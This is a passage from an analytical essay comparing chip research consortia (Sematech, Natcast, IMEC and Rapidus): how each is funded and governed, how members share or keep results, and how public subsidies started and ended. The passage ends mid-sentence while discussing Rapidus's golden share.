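Japan's computer industry pursued more approaches than ICOT did because the companies had remained separate. They continued to study neural networks and other alternatives in their own laboratories, and most of their engineers never worked on logic machines. The mistake of choosing logic machines therefore occupied about a hundred researchers at a time and used a good deal of public money, but it didn't ruin the industry. The single national computer company that MITI had wanted in 1960 could have assigned far more of the country's engineers to the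 same work, although its managers might also have cancelled it sooner.

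## Who pays, who leaves and when the state stops paying: Sematech

Sematech's members paid about half of its costs, whereas the Fifth Generation companies had no money at stake. The members changed Sematech's programme within about two years, and three of them left.

In 1985 Japan overtook the United States in chip production. Charles Sporck, the head of National Semiconductor, urged other American chipmakers to act together. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that they had until then preferred to deal with the government only as a customer. In early 1987 a Defense Department advisory board recommended spending $200 million a year on a chip manufacturing institute. The panel behind the recommendation included people from companies that later joined Sematech, according to *DRAM Scam*, a hostile 1992 article in Reason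 by a lawyer who represented foreign clients in trade matters.

Congress authorised up to $100 million a year for Sematech for five years. Federal, state and local money together could cover at most half of its research costs, according to GAO, the agency that audits federal spending for Congress. The Defense Department paid through grants, which left the research programme to the members. DARPA, the department's research agency, had a non-voting seat on the board.

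Irwin and Klenow list fourteen founding members in August 1987, while Flamm and Wang count thirteen in 1987 and a fourteenth in 1988. The members together had about 80% of American chipmaking capacity. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the discussion of Moore's talk, doubted that the companies would have formed Sematech without the government. Its involvement made most of them feel that staying out was too risky.

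### Dues

Each member paid 1% of its chip sales a year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The last column of the table is calculated for a firm that spends 12.3% of its sales on research, the average in 1989 for American companies that sold chips on the open market.

| Annual chip sales | 1% of sales | Dues | Dues as share of sales | Dues as share of research budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
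| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | 2% | 16% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 1% | 8% |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $15 million | 0.3% | 2.4% |

Better manufacturing methods are usually worth more to a firm that makes more chips. Suppose Sematech found a way to cut each member's annual costs by 1% of its sales. After paying its dues, the smallest firm in the table would lose $0.5 million a year, the middle one would break even and the largest would gain $35 million.

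Executives at small firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. Cypress's president, T. J. Rodgers, became Sematech's most vocal critic. GAO interviewed executives at ten chipmakers outside the consortium, including Cypress, for *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). Most of the executives said they had stayed out mainly because their firms were too small to pay the minimum dues.

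Sematech replied that every member had one vote and equal access to the results, and that the dues kept large members from dominating. This is a reasonable defence of the maximum dues, because without a cap the firm with $5 billion in sales would have paid $50 million, half of the members' usual $100 million, and could have crippled the consortium by leaving. The argument does less to justify the minimum dues. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership that would admit small firms to parts of the programme.

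Late joiners also had to pay dues for every year since Sematech began, so that firms wouldn't wait to see whether it succeeded. By 1992 even the smallest newcomer would have owed several million dollars. The board agreed in principle to drop this rule after 1992, but hadn't yet changed the agreement because no company was seriously applying. Almost no new American company ever joined, although the number of chipmakers had grown rapidly, and Moore considered this one of Sematech's disappointments.

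### Members first

Members also wanted something that outsiders couldn't get. At first, a supplier that developed a machine with Sematech's money could sell it only to members for one year. Sematech licensed its knowledge only to members for two years, and then to other American firms for a small royalty.

Rodgers discovered the equipment rule by accident. In 1989 his engineers visited Westech, which made wafer-polishing machines, and the company wouldn't let them see one machine. The next year, as an expert witness in a lawsuit over whether Sematech had to pay local taxes, he read the contract that explained why. Sematech defended the rule by saying that its members had paid for the technology.

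Equipment makers disliked the rule too, because a supplier that had to turn away most of the world's chipmakers for a year would struggle to compete with Japanese suppliers. In 1991 Sematech replaced the rule with a right for members to order and receive new machines first, which Irwin and Klenow describe as a head start of six to nine months. Sematech also dropped the two-year limit on licences.

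These changes helped the suppliers but made free riding easier. A chipmaker outside Sematech, whether American or Japanese, could now wait a few months and buy the same machine without having paid for its development. According to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), Rockwell, a member, said that American chipmakers could not catch up unless American suppliers were competitive with Japanese ones, but that the members lost much of their advantage when those suppliers sold their best machines in Japan.

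Some members got part of their dues back when Sematech bought new machines and installed them in the members' factories for testing. Rodgers found from court documents that Intel had received a $1.5 million machine this way, plus $0.7 million towards installing it and $1.2 million for evaluating it. The $3.4 million total was 23% of Intel's yearly dues. Reason argued that such deals raised the government's real share of the costs. That is partly right, but Intel did some work in return, since testing a machine takes engineers and factory time.

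### A factory with no customers

Sematech's planners first considered making memory chips for sale. According to Reason, the remaining American makers of those chips didn't want a new competitor, and IBM worried that it would have to buy the chips if nobody else did. The founders therefore barred Sematech from selling chips. This kept its work precompetitive but left its new factory in Austin, Texas, without customers.

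Sematech originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, mostly on building and running this factory. IBM and AT&T donated production processes to start with. Engineers would use the factory to show how to make chips with narrower lines, from 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) down to 0.35 by the end of 1992. They reached 0.8 microns in 1989, but private companies had been selling such chips since 1986.

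Rodgers, Sematech's leading critic, had argued from the start that nobody could learn to manufacture without manufacturing. Chipmakers' costs usually fall as they produce more, because they find and fix the causes of defects. Moore, one of Sematech's main backers, also remembered concluding that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. Since the two agreed on this despite their opposing views of Sematech, they were probably right. The ban on sales reassured members that Sematech wouldn't compete with them, but it made the original programme much harder to carry out.

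Moore recalled that some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. Sematech lacked full-time leadership at first and made little progress despite heavy spending on production lines.

Staffing went better. About 220 of the 400 technical staff were on loan from members for 6 to 30 months. CSIS reports that many companies sent their most talented engineers. Sematech's first two chief executives, Robert Noyce and William Spencer, pressed them to, and the companies wanted full value for their dues.

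Some of these engineers arrived with pet projects from their own companies, so Sematech set up a council to decide which projects to fund. GAO interviewed 19 engineers who had returned to their employers, and almost all said they would accept the posting again. Thirteen thought it had been valuable for their careers. The sample is small, but it suggests that a posting to a consortium didn't have to hurt an engineer's prospects at their own company.

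### The turn to equipment makers

In 1989 Sematech asked its members what equipment they planned to buy for their most advanced factories. Less than 40% of it would come from American suppliers. Sematech concluded that these suppliers wouldn't survive such a loss of business and made them its priority.

Sematech's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, or 56% of that year's $233 million budget. GAO puts all outside research at 48% of the 1991 budget, but both shares are far above what was originally planned. Sematech cut equipment purchases for its own factory from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990. It also gave up work on testing, assembling and packaging finished chips. By 1992 it was using only about 60% of the factory's capacity.

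GAO thought Sematech should have studied the suppliers before it began, so that it could have built a cheaper factory for testing individual machines. Sematech's officials answered that a consortium has to be able to change its plans. GAO's criticism seems fair, because American suppliers had been losing market share since the early 1980s. But the officials also had a point, since Sematech corrected its mistake about two years after its founding, while the Fifth Generation project kept to its special machines for about eight years after other researchers began to abandon theirs. Sematech's members had their own money at stake, and they didn't need to renegotiate a government contract to change their plans.

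The new programme resembled the VLSI project's work with common suppliers, except that the American suppliers had a representative on the board, while the Japanese ones had been kept out of the discussions. Between 1988 and 1992 Sematech spent $145 million on lithography, mainly with two American companies, GCA and Silicon Valley Group. In July 1992 GAO reported that both had introduced machines that closed the technology gap with Japan. GCA nevertheless had too few customers and shut down. CSIS calls Sematech's $75 million investment in GCA perhaps the consortium's biggest failure.

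### Three departures

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving Sematech, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that it had stopped developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies instead. Harris and LSI Logic told GAO that they had got less out of Sematech than they expected when they joined. Six other members said they were at least breaking even.

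Harris's departure was awkward for the Defense Department, which was paying for Sematech partly to secure its own supply of chips. Harris was the department's largest chip supplier in 1991.

A member had to give two years' notice before leaving, so a firm that paid $10 million a year still owed $20 million after deciding to leave. The rule protected the other members, who would otherwise have had to make up the lost money at once or cancel contracts with suppliers. Some firms left less than two years after their departure was announced. GAO counted LSI Logic as a former member by July 1992, six months after the announcement, so the company must have given notice earlier or negotiated a quicker exit.

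The departures were a loss, but on balance the right to leave seems to have been useful. Sematech could change its programme without persuading every member, because members who disagreed could leave. The members who stayed could also have left, so their continued payments are better evidence that they valued the research than anything they said about it.

The right to leave was a weak check on the programme itself, though. None of the three firms was among the largest members, and a threat to leave would have had more effect from IBM or Intel. Sematech went on funding equipment makers after the three left, and their departure removed the members most likely to argue for process research.

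Sematech's officials suggested that the government could keep paying until one of the largest members withdrew because the benefits were too small. This test would have been inexpensive and fairly reliable, since a company deciding whether to pay has to consider what it gets. But it would have ignored the smaller members, who had the most reason to be unhappy. The three departures didn't meet this test, but a departure by AT&T would have. In February 1994 the press reported that AT&T had given notice to keep open the option of leaving in two years.

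### When the subsidy ended

The government's five-year commitment ran out in 1992, and nobody had set criteria for ending federal funding. Sematech wanted another five years at $100 million a year. DARPA proposed giving it $80 million for 1993. After that, DARPA would spend the same amount each year on whichever projects best met the military's needs, and Sematech would have to compete for the money with universities and individual companies.

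DARPA and Sematech wanted different research. DARPA was interested in factories that could make small batches of many kinds of chip cheaply, and said American chipmakers' methods suited large volumes of one product. Sematech's officials feared that DARPA's plan would replace research that members could use in two or three years with research that would take another ten to reach a factory.

When GAO asked the twelve remaining members whether they would make up the missing $20 million, ten said or indicated that they wouldn't. They may have been bargaining, because a member that offered to pay more would have weakened the case for the subsidy. According to Flamm and Wang, the members paid more after the subsidy ended than they had before.

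Congress renewed the funding in 1993. Reason had warned that temporary federal help is hard to end because companies and officials both come to depend on it. But in mid-1994 Sematech announced that it would stop taking federal money in about 1997. Moore said this surprised people in Washington. Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an unwritten understanding in 1987 that federal support would end after ten years if the consortium succeeded, so the decision may have been less generous than it looked.

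Sources give different years for the end of the funding. Flamm and Wang write that it ended in fiscal 1996 by mutual agreement, while the National Research Council says it fell to zero in 1997. These dates are compatible, because federal fiscal year 1997 began in October 1996. CSIS writes that government support was lacking after 1993, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Moore put total federal spending on Sematech at about $850 million. Spending that much at no more than $100 million a year would have taken more than eight years, so a date around 1996 is much more likely.

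### Foreign members

Sematech admitted only American-owned companies while it received the subsidy. It turned away a Japanese applicant in 1988. Irwin and Klenow say the applicant was Hitachi's American subsidiary, while Flamm and Wang say it was NEC, which had a factory in the United States.

The rule didn't stop members from working with the same companies elsewhere. By 1991 AT&T had an agreement with NEC to share technology, and Texas Instruments was developing memory chips with Hitachi. Some of what these two members learned at Sematech could have reached Japan through such alliances, although both had their own reasons to be careful.

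In 1995 Sematech decided to work with foreign firms on the move from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area, so it holds more than twice as many chips, but it needs new versions of almost every machine in the factory. Suppliers couldn't afford to develop new generations of machines for both sizes. Moore thought the whole industry had to change size in "lock step", and called this a perfect example of where Sematech could help. If the American members had chosen a date alone, suppliers would still have had to guess when their Asian and European customers would follow.

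Coordination could also spread a mistake across the industry. Some suppliers complained that, at Sematech's urging, they had invested in 300-millimetre machines before chipmakers were ready to buy them. A single company that misjudges the timing keeps only its own suppliers waiting.

Foreign companies, including Philips, Hyundai and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, joined in 1996. In 1998 Sematech formed a separate body, International Sematech, for the growing number of projects with foreign members, and a year later Sematech reorganised under that name. By 2003 it had eight American and five foreign members. The ban on foreign companies had made sense while Congress was paying to help American ones, but once the members were paying for everything, foreign chipmakers could help share the cost.

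CSIS says that Sematech shrank after the subsidy ended and that foreign members made up only part of the difference. This doesn't contradict Flamm and Wang. For example, an increase in members' payments from $100 million to $150 million would still have left the budget a quarter below its earlier $200 million.

Sematech later moved from Texas to Albany, New York, where a state university's nanotechnology college eventually absorbed it. CSIS blames Sematech's long decline on the lack of public money and contrasts it with IMEC, which still receives a quarter of its budget from public sources. The lack of public money probably mattered, but Sematech's success may also have made it less necessary. In 1992 a spokesman for the equipment makers' trade association said that Sematech's main achievement was to get chipmakers and suppliers talking, and that they might now keep talking without it.

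### Natcast

In a defence law for fiscal 2021, Congress ordered the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a consortium of companies and public bodies to do advanced chip research. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for this centre and other chip research. CSIS, drawing lessons from Sematech, warned that the centre was very unlikely to support itself within five years, although the Act's provisions assumed it would.

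In 2023 the department had a selection committee choose a board, which formed a nonprofit company, Natcast, to run the centre. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Natcast's creators hoped it would last for decades. They made it independent partly to protect long-term research from yearly changes in government funding. Natcast registered about 200 companies and universities as members, and those that paid would get access to its laboratories and could apply for its research money. It planned to spend up to $825 million on a lithography centre in Albany, where Sematech had eventually moved, and to open other sites in Arizona and California.

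In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department completed agreements that brought Natcast's funding to $7.4 billion. Seven months later, the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, declared in the department's *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025) that the agreement had never been valid. The Justice Department had informally advised under Biden that the plan was legal, but later concluded that officials broke the law by creating a corporation to act as a government agency without permission from Congress. Lutnick also called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists and objected that the agreement restricted what later administrations could do.

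Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September 2025. The Commerce Department recovered most of the money it had paid, but $64.1 million had already gone to leases and other closing costs, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). GAO estimates that the change also wasted at least two years of planning.

Natcast's closure shows the danger of depending on one funder. Sematech's members had paid half its costs from the beginning and could carry on when the government stopped paying. Natcast's members had paid too little to keep it running, and its legal independence didn't protect it when the department cancelled its funding. Natcast closed before it could do much research, so its closure doesn't show whether the research would have been useful.

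Recruiting members may also be harder next time. A former Commerce official told Zhang that companies had spent years helping to plan the centre and that many would probably not join a replacement.

The department has since used chip research money mainly to fund individual companies, often in exchange for shares. Officials called this a "venture capital-style approach". By July 2026 it had awarded $900 million to three firms, all of which agreed to give it shares. In October it promised up to $389 million to another four, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). In November it added up to $38 million for Diraq, a quantum computing company, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026). The government may profit from its shares if a company does well, but a company with its own award has no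 particular reason to share its results with rivals.

The law still requires a consortium. In April 2026 the department published a new charter under which it would run the centre itself, with companies and other government bodies as members. A month later its officials told GAO that they hadn't yet approached the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which the charter names as members. GAO found no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements and recommended that the department write one by August 2027. The department agreed.

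## Research bought from a neutral institute: IMEC

About a year before Natcast closed, The Republic of Agora (2024) presented IMEC, a Belgian research institute, as a model for Natcast. TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which make the world's most advanced chips and compete for customers, all pay for research at its laboratories in Leuven. None of them owns IMEC, and each signs its own contract and buys a place in the programmes it wants.

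IMEC grew out of a technology programme that the Flemish regional government launched in 1982. In 1984, its first year, it had revenues of €6.5 million, more than 90% of which came from public grants. *IP Models to Orchestrate Innovation Ecosystems* (Leten, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues, 2013) reports that by 2011 revenues had reached €300 million and the public share had fallen to 15%. Two of the paper's five authors worked at IMEC, and most of its evidence comes from IMEC's managers and internal documents. It is therefore a good source on IMEC's rules but a weaker one on whether those rules explain IMEC's success.

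The latest figures come from IMEC's *Annual and sustainability report 2025* (2026).

| Item | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Operating income | €1,217 million |
| Turnover, excluding public funding | €846 million (70%) |
| Public grants and subsidies | €317 million (26%) |
| Workforce | 6,577, of whom 3,603 are on IMEC's payroll |
| Researchers lent by partner companies | 719 |
| Doctoral researchers | 814 |
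| Collaborations | More than 600 |

IMEC doesn't give a number of partner companies, and one company can have several collaborations.

The public share has almost certainly risen since 2011. The two percentages may not count exactly the same grants, but the sums behind them grew from roughly €45 million to €317 million. The 26% figure also excludes some public support. IMEC saved €37 million in 2025 through a tax exemption on scientists' wages, and the Flemish government has put €188 million of share capital into a subsidiary that runs a new pilot line.

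IMEC's NanoIC pilot line is a small factory for trying out new production steps on real wafers. It is part of the EU Chips Act, a European programme to strengthen chipmaking, and officially opened in February 2026, according to All About Industries' *NanoIC Pilot Line Officially Opened on the Imec Campus in Belgium* (2026). The first phase extended an existing cleanroom, and IMEC has bought land for a second building. IMEC also runs a laboratory with the Dutch company ASML in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, to test ASML's newest generation of lithography machines.

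### Joining a programme

IMEC divides research by its distance from the market. It works with universities on anything 8 to 15 years away, and with one company at a time on anything 2 or 3 years away. Rivals share the research in between through what IMEC calls industrial affiliation programmes. The first two began between 1992 and 1994, and 587 companies had joined at least one by 2013.

IMEC starts researching a subject before it has partners for it. In 2005, after discussions with universities and companies, its researchers began experimenting with ways to stack chips. They also surveyed what other laboratories were trying. IMEC opened a programme on the subject in 2008, and five years later it had 34 industrial partners, including chipmakers, chip designers and suppliers.

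A company joins in this way:

1. It negotiates a contract with IMEC alone, which sets the subject and the results it may use.
2. It pays an entrance fee and then a yearly fee. These cover IMEC's laboratories, staff and earlier research.
3. It gets access to the relevant background knowledge, meaning what IMEC has already learned from university research and previous programmes. Outsiders can rarely license this.
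4. It can send researchers, called residents, to work in Leuven alongside IMEC's staff.
5. Its people attend progress meetings, held every week or two for research teams and twice a year for senior managers, who also discuss whether to continue. The contract determines which meetings they may attend.

In the chip-stacking programme, suppliers provided 14% of the money, public funds 2%, and chipmakers and other companies the remaining 84%. If the 34 partners had split the private share equally, each would have paid about 3% of the cost.

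The fees partly solve the free-riding problem that Kamien, Muller and Zang described, because the contract fixes each partner's contribution. IMEC also employed 69% of the chip-stacking team, while 24% were residents, so a company that sent weak engineers would have done less damage than at MCC. Most partners presumably still withhold their best ideas.

### What each partner can see and use

IMEC sorts a programme's results into layers, labelled R0, R1, R1* and R2, by who owns them and who may use them. Suppose two rival chipmakers, A and B, join a programme on insulating films for chips, along with E, which makes machines that deposit such films. This example follows the rules that Leten and colleagues describe, and IMEC has run a similar programme with several competing equipment makers.

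| Result | Owner | Chipmaker A | Chipmaker B | Equipment maker E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMEC's earlier research on films | IMEC | May use it | May use it | May use what concerns its machines |
| IMEC's staff find out why films crack (R0) | IMEC | May use it | May use it | May use what concerns its machines |
| A's resident and IMEC's staff invent a way to repair films (R1) | IMEC and A | Uses it as co-owner | May use it | May use what concerns its machines |
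| E's resident and IMEC's staff measure how E's own material performs (R1*) | IMEC and E | Sees general findings only | Sees general findings only | Sees everything |
| IMEC adapts a film to A's production process, at A's expense (R2) | A | Sole use | Sees nothing | Sees nothing |

B can use the repair method in its own chips, although A helped to invent it, but B can't pass its licence on to anyone else. A accepts this because it gets the same rights over whatever B's residents invent, and because as a co-owner it can also license the method to outsiders. If an outsider copies the method without permission, A has to try to settle before going to court. IMEC usually stays out of these lawsuits, since the defendant may be a partner in another programme.

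The R1* layer exists because E's competitors may also be in the programme and could otherwise learn exactly where E's material performs badly. A and B would presumably like to see those measurements before buying a machine, but they have to ask E for them.

A can use its private results (R2) to turn shared knowledge into an advantage over B. Without such an advantage, A would have little reason to pay, as in Katz and Ordover's case of identical products. At IMEC, each partner combines the shared results with its own private ones, so it ends up with a different set of results from its rivals.

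The contracts can't control what people remember. An IMEC researcher who has spent six months on A's private project may later work next to B's resident. The researcher can keep A's data secret and still know which approaches are a waste of time. Physical security is also a worry. In 2025, after partners' audits and some internal incidents, IMEC installed more cameras and tightened its badge and exit controls.

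### Why rivals trust it

IMEC doesn't sell chips in competition with its partners, so a chipmaker can discuss its plans there without informing a competitor directly. Hitachi, by contrast, was both a chipmaker and an equipment maker when it shared a laboratory with NEC. IMEC isn't entirely neutral, because it invests in start-ups that use its technology, and it made about €42 million in 2025 from selling stakes in two of them. A partner that competes with one of these start-ups has some reason to be careful. But IMEC earns far more from its partners and other customers, so it would be foolish to risk that income for a start-up.

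IMEC's many customers also attract equipment makers. A supplier that installs an early machine at one chipmaker's factory hears from only that customer and may have to keep what it learns secret from other chipmakers. At IMEC it can reach several customers at once. The laboratory in Veldhoven gives the largest chipmakers access to a prototype so that they can start using ASML's machines in production sooner. IMEC reports that ASML also signed an agreement in March 2025 to install its machines on the NanoIC pilot line.

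Suppliers often contribute equipment and expertise to IMEC instead of cash. The equipment attracts chipmakers, and their presence attracts more suppliers. Sematech looks worse by comparison because it had to spend heavily on its suppliers, though this is a little unfair because many of them were struggling to survive.

### Where neutrality breaks down

According to Leten and colleagues, only the largest companies, such as TSMC, Intel and Samsung, can afford long-term applied research of their own. IMEC can least afford to lose the fees of these partners, which could also manage without IMEC most easily. IMEC made an operating profit of €96 million in 2025. Losing 11% of its turnover would have wiped out that profit if costs had stayed the same. IMEC doesn't publish what each partner pays, so it is hard to tell whether any single company pays that much. A company that did could probably change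 a programme just by mentioning that its contract was about to end.

IMEC can be neutral between companies but not between countries, because it must follow government restrictions on who may receive advanced chip technology. It screens partners against sanctions lists and checks the nationality of people who work on site. A committee on security and defence assesses partners for geopolitical risk and for technology that also has military uses. A company that behaves well may therefore still lose access because of its government's disputes with other countries. Sematech chose to exclude foreign companies while Congress funded it, whereas IMEC wants customers from everywhere but can be forced by government rules to turn some away.

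Public funders also expect something in return. Flanders awarded IMEC €160 million for 2025, of which €88 million was basic funding tied to performance targets. The other €72 million was for particular purposes, including start-ups, doctoral research and projects with Flemish research centres. For one of these schemes, imec.icon, IMEC decided on projects jointly with the Flemish and Brussels funding agencies (IMEC, 2021). The Dutch and Florida governments also support IMEC's work in their regions.

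So far this seems to have done little harm to the shared programmes, because most of the local conditions apply to other work. Public money made up only 2% of the chip-stacking programme's funding. The NanoIC line could be harder to manage. European taxpayers are paying for it to strengthen Europe's chip industry, while the three chipmakers IMEC names most often are American, Taiwanese and Korean. If European politicians decide that foreign rivals are benefiting too much from it, IMEC will have trouble satisfying both its funders and its customers.

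The research may also become harder to share. Leten and colleagues expected chipmakers to put more effort into adding new functions to chips and less into shrinking transistors. Shrinking followed a timetable that the whole industry shared, so IMEC could plan years ahead. New functions depend on changing markets, and partners would want more of the results for themselves.

### IMEC and Sematech

IMEC signs a separate contract with each partner, and no partner needs the others' consent. It can therefore start a programme once the first few important partners have signed, whereas Sematech's members had to agree on one. In exchange, IMEC takes the risk that nobody will buy. That risk is a useful discipline, which the Fifth Generation project lacked because MITI paid for everything. A company can also use IMEC to try an alternative to the approach it is taking in its own laboratories.

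At IMEC, the three firms that left Sematech could have bought process research and ignored the work with equipment makers. But a partner that is interested in a programme's subject and dislikes its direction can only complain at the meetings or leave, so it has less power than a Sematech member had.

Leaving IMEC is easier than leaving Sematech, because a partner can let its contract run out instead of giving two years' notice, and can keep using any patents it co-owns. Joining late is also easier. Newcomers pay an entrance fee for earlier work, as they paid back dues at Sematech, but the fee covers only the background to the programme they want.

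The biggest difference is who keeps the knowledge. Sematech gave its members access to all its results, whereas IMEC owns or co-owns most of the shared results, or at least has the right to license them, and uses them as background for the next programme. Partners are in effect paying to build a collection of results that IMEC will later charge them to use. They still get research for a fraction of its cost, so this may be a good bargain, but it makes them more dependent on IMEC over time. Unlike the VLSI laboratory, IMEC has no closing date, and with 3,600 employees it will always have a reason to propose another programme.

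### Why there are so few IMECs

IMEC relied mostly on public money for about eight years before it launched its first affiliation programme. Flanders has continued to make multi-year commitments. In 2017 it promised five years of support and raised the annual grant to €108 million, according to IEN Europe's *Imec's Longer-term Strategic Research Financed by Flemish Government* (2017). Natcast did not have such secure funding, and different ownership rules would not have saved it.

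Belgium also has no leading chipmaker of its own. An American institute would face pressure to favour Intel, and a Korean one to favour Samsung, so rival firms would hesitate to send engineers there. This argument is plausible but hard to test with one example. Many small countries lack a leading chipmaker and still have no institute like IMEC, so this can't be the whole explanation.

IMEC's accumulated equipment and knowledge are probably the hardest part to copy. Its buildings and equipment were worth €604 million in its accounts at the end of 2025, and it had spent €178 million on them that year. A government with enough money could match this, but it couldn't so easily buy the results of thirty years of shared programmes. In 2013 IMEC got only 1–2% of its revenues from selling or licensing technology directly, because it preferred to save anything useful for future programmes.

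When IMEC wanted to extend its model to medicine, it knew about chips but not about drugs or patients, so it planned to work with a second institute that had its own partners and background knowledge. A neutral AI institute would likewise need something worth paying for before the labs had any reason to join. It is much quicker for a company to become a customer of an existing institute, as Rapidus did when it joined IMEC's core programme.

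## A new manufacturer owned by many companies: Rapidus

The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus pays for research at IMEC too, but it plans to use what it learns to make and sell chips. Its owners, companies from many industries, gave it its own managers, staff and factory, and kept running their existing businesses.

A jointly owned company like Rapidus lies between a consortium and a merger. As in a merger, one management makes the decisions and one company owns the results. But the owners share only the new business, so they can keep competing in everything else. A shareholder gets votes, dividends and perhaps a profit when it sells its shares. Unlike a consortium member, it has no automatic right to the company's know-how.

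### The owners

Japan's industry minister presented Rapidus at a press conference on 11 November 2022. Clarke (2022), in *Consortium forms Rapidus to get Japan back into chip race at 2nm*, lists the eight founders as Toyota, Denso, Sony, NTT, SoftBank, NEC, Kioxia and MUFG Bank, which together invested 7.3 billion yen. Seven put in 1 billion yen each and MUFG Bank put in 300 million, so no founder had control or risked much. On the same day, the industry ministry (METI) announced 70 billion yen for the company's research, nearly ten times the founders' combined investment.

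None of the eight made advanced logic chips, the kind that do a computer's calculations. Kioxia makes memory chips, and Sony's chip business is mainly image sensors. In February 2026 the founders invested again and 24 other companies joined them (full list in Rapidus, 2026). The table groups some of these investors by what they could gain from Rapidus besides a return on their shares.

| Possible interest | Shareholders (founders in italics) |
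|---|---|
| Buying chips | *Toyota*, *Denso*, *Sony*, *NTT*, *SoftBank*, *NEC*, Honda, Fujitsu |
| Selling machines, materials, power or services | Canon, Fujifilm, Dai Nippon Printing, JX Advanced Metals, Ushio, Hokkaido Electric Power, Nippon Express |
| Lending | *MUFG Bank*, Mizuho Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, the Development Bank of Japan and five regional banks |
| Supplying technology | IBM Japan |

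Many of these companies are rivals, such as Toyota and Honda, NTT and SoftBank, and NEC and Fujitsu, but they aren't contributing the research they compete on to Rapidus. NEC, Fujitsu and Kioxia's former parent, Toshiba, all belonged to the VLSI project, where they spent about a year arguing over which chip research to share. By contrast, none of Rapidus's owners had a 2-nanometre process to protect in 2022. That made it easier to bring them into one company, but it also makes Rapidus poor evidence of whether rivals can pool their research.

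### Where the technology comes from

Rapidus gets its basic process from IBM. The two companies had signed a partnership to develop IBM's 2-nanometre technology by December 2022, when The Japan Times (2022) reported that Rapidus wanted to invest several trillion yen. Rapidus then sent engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, and began moving the process to a new factory in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. It joined IMEC's core programme in fiscal 2023 to work on patterning with extreme ultraviolet light, which has the shortest wavelength that chipmakers use. (Japan's fiscal years begin in April.)

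This is a little like secondment, but the engineers are learning from a technology supplier that doesn't mass-produce advanced chips itself, which avoids the usual worries about leaks between competitors. It also leaves Rapidus dependent on a foreign company, so before approving Rapidus's business plan, the government's advisers checked that its technology licences would continue.

Rapidus's own idea is to process wafers one at a time at every step. Chip factories normally run some steps on batches of wafers, which is cheaper per wafer but makes each wafer wait. Rapidus hopes that this method, combined with a new transport system, will let it see the effect of each change sooner and deliver small orders faster. The plan depends on enough customers being willing to pay for speed.

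METI set up a second body alongside Rapidus, the Leading-edge Semiconductor Technology Center (LSTC), to do open research that Rapidus could use in production. LSTC is a research association, the same legal form that the VLSI companies used, but its membership was very different. METI's *Basic Semiconductor Revitalization Strategy in Japan* lists four universities, four national research institutes and one company, Rapidus, as members.

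Rapidus and LSTC also shared leaders. Tetsuro Higashi, a former president of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, chaired both, and Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, sat on the committee that planned LSTC's research. These ties should keep the research relevant to production, but LSTC began with no second chipmaker that could object if the programme favoured Rapidus too much. METI also expected LSTC to work closely with the American National Semiconductor Technology Center, whose operator, Natcast, closed in 2025.

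### Who has paid

The Japanese government has supported Rapidus by commissioning research from it and, since February 2026, by buying shares through the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under METI. The figures below for commissioned research are upper limits from METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定*.

| Fiscal year | State research funding (billion yen) | State share purchases | Other share purchases |
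|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70 | 0 | 7.3 |
| 2023 | 260 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 590 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 802.5 | 100 | 167.6 |
| 2026, to June | 631.5 | 150 | 0 |
| Total | 2,354 | 250 | 174.9 |

By June 2026 the state had committed about 2.6 trillion yen and the companies 175 billion, or 6% of the total. The private share is actually slightly smaller, because the companies' figure includes money from the Development Bank of Japan, a government institution. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026) gives a state total of 2.454 trillion yen, which matches the table without the June share purchase.

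Sematech's members paid about half its costs, and the VLSI companies paid more than half of theirs. DIGITIMES reports that individual companies put between 0.5 and 20 billion yen into Rapidus's 2026 round. A large company can afford to lose that much, so its investment may show goodwill towards METI as much as confidence in the business. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus* reports that the government directly persuaded companies to invest. However, companies put in 29% more in this round than the 130 billion yen METI had expected.

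Rapidus has yet to secure most of the money it needs. It now expects to invest more than 7 trillion yen, up from the roughly 5 trillion it planned earlier, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). A little over 4 trillion is for the 2-nanometre generation and the rest is for later generations. After existing commitments from the state and companies, Rapidus still needs more than 4 trillion yen. The government is considering another 300 billion for fiscal 2027. Rapidus hopes to raise about 1 trillion yen in private share capital in total and to borrow more than 2 trillion, with government guarantees for lenders. It would have to cover the remainder from sales or further public support.

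### Votes and the golden share

After the February investment, the government was Rapidus's largest shareholder, but it had only 11.5% of the votes and held most of its stake in shares that normally carry no voting rights. In November 2025, METI's advisers on the Industrial Structure Council had recommended that the state hold at most one percentage point more than the largest private shareholder. They wanted managers to decide quickly, and they worried that foreign customers and investors might avoid a company that appeared to be controlled by the Japanese government.

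The state can convert its non-voting shares into voting ones in an emergency, which the rules define as one of these:

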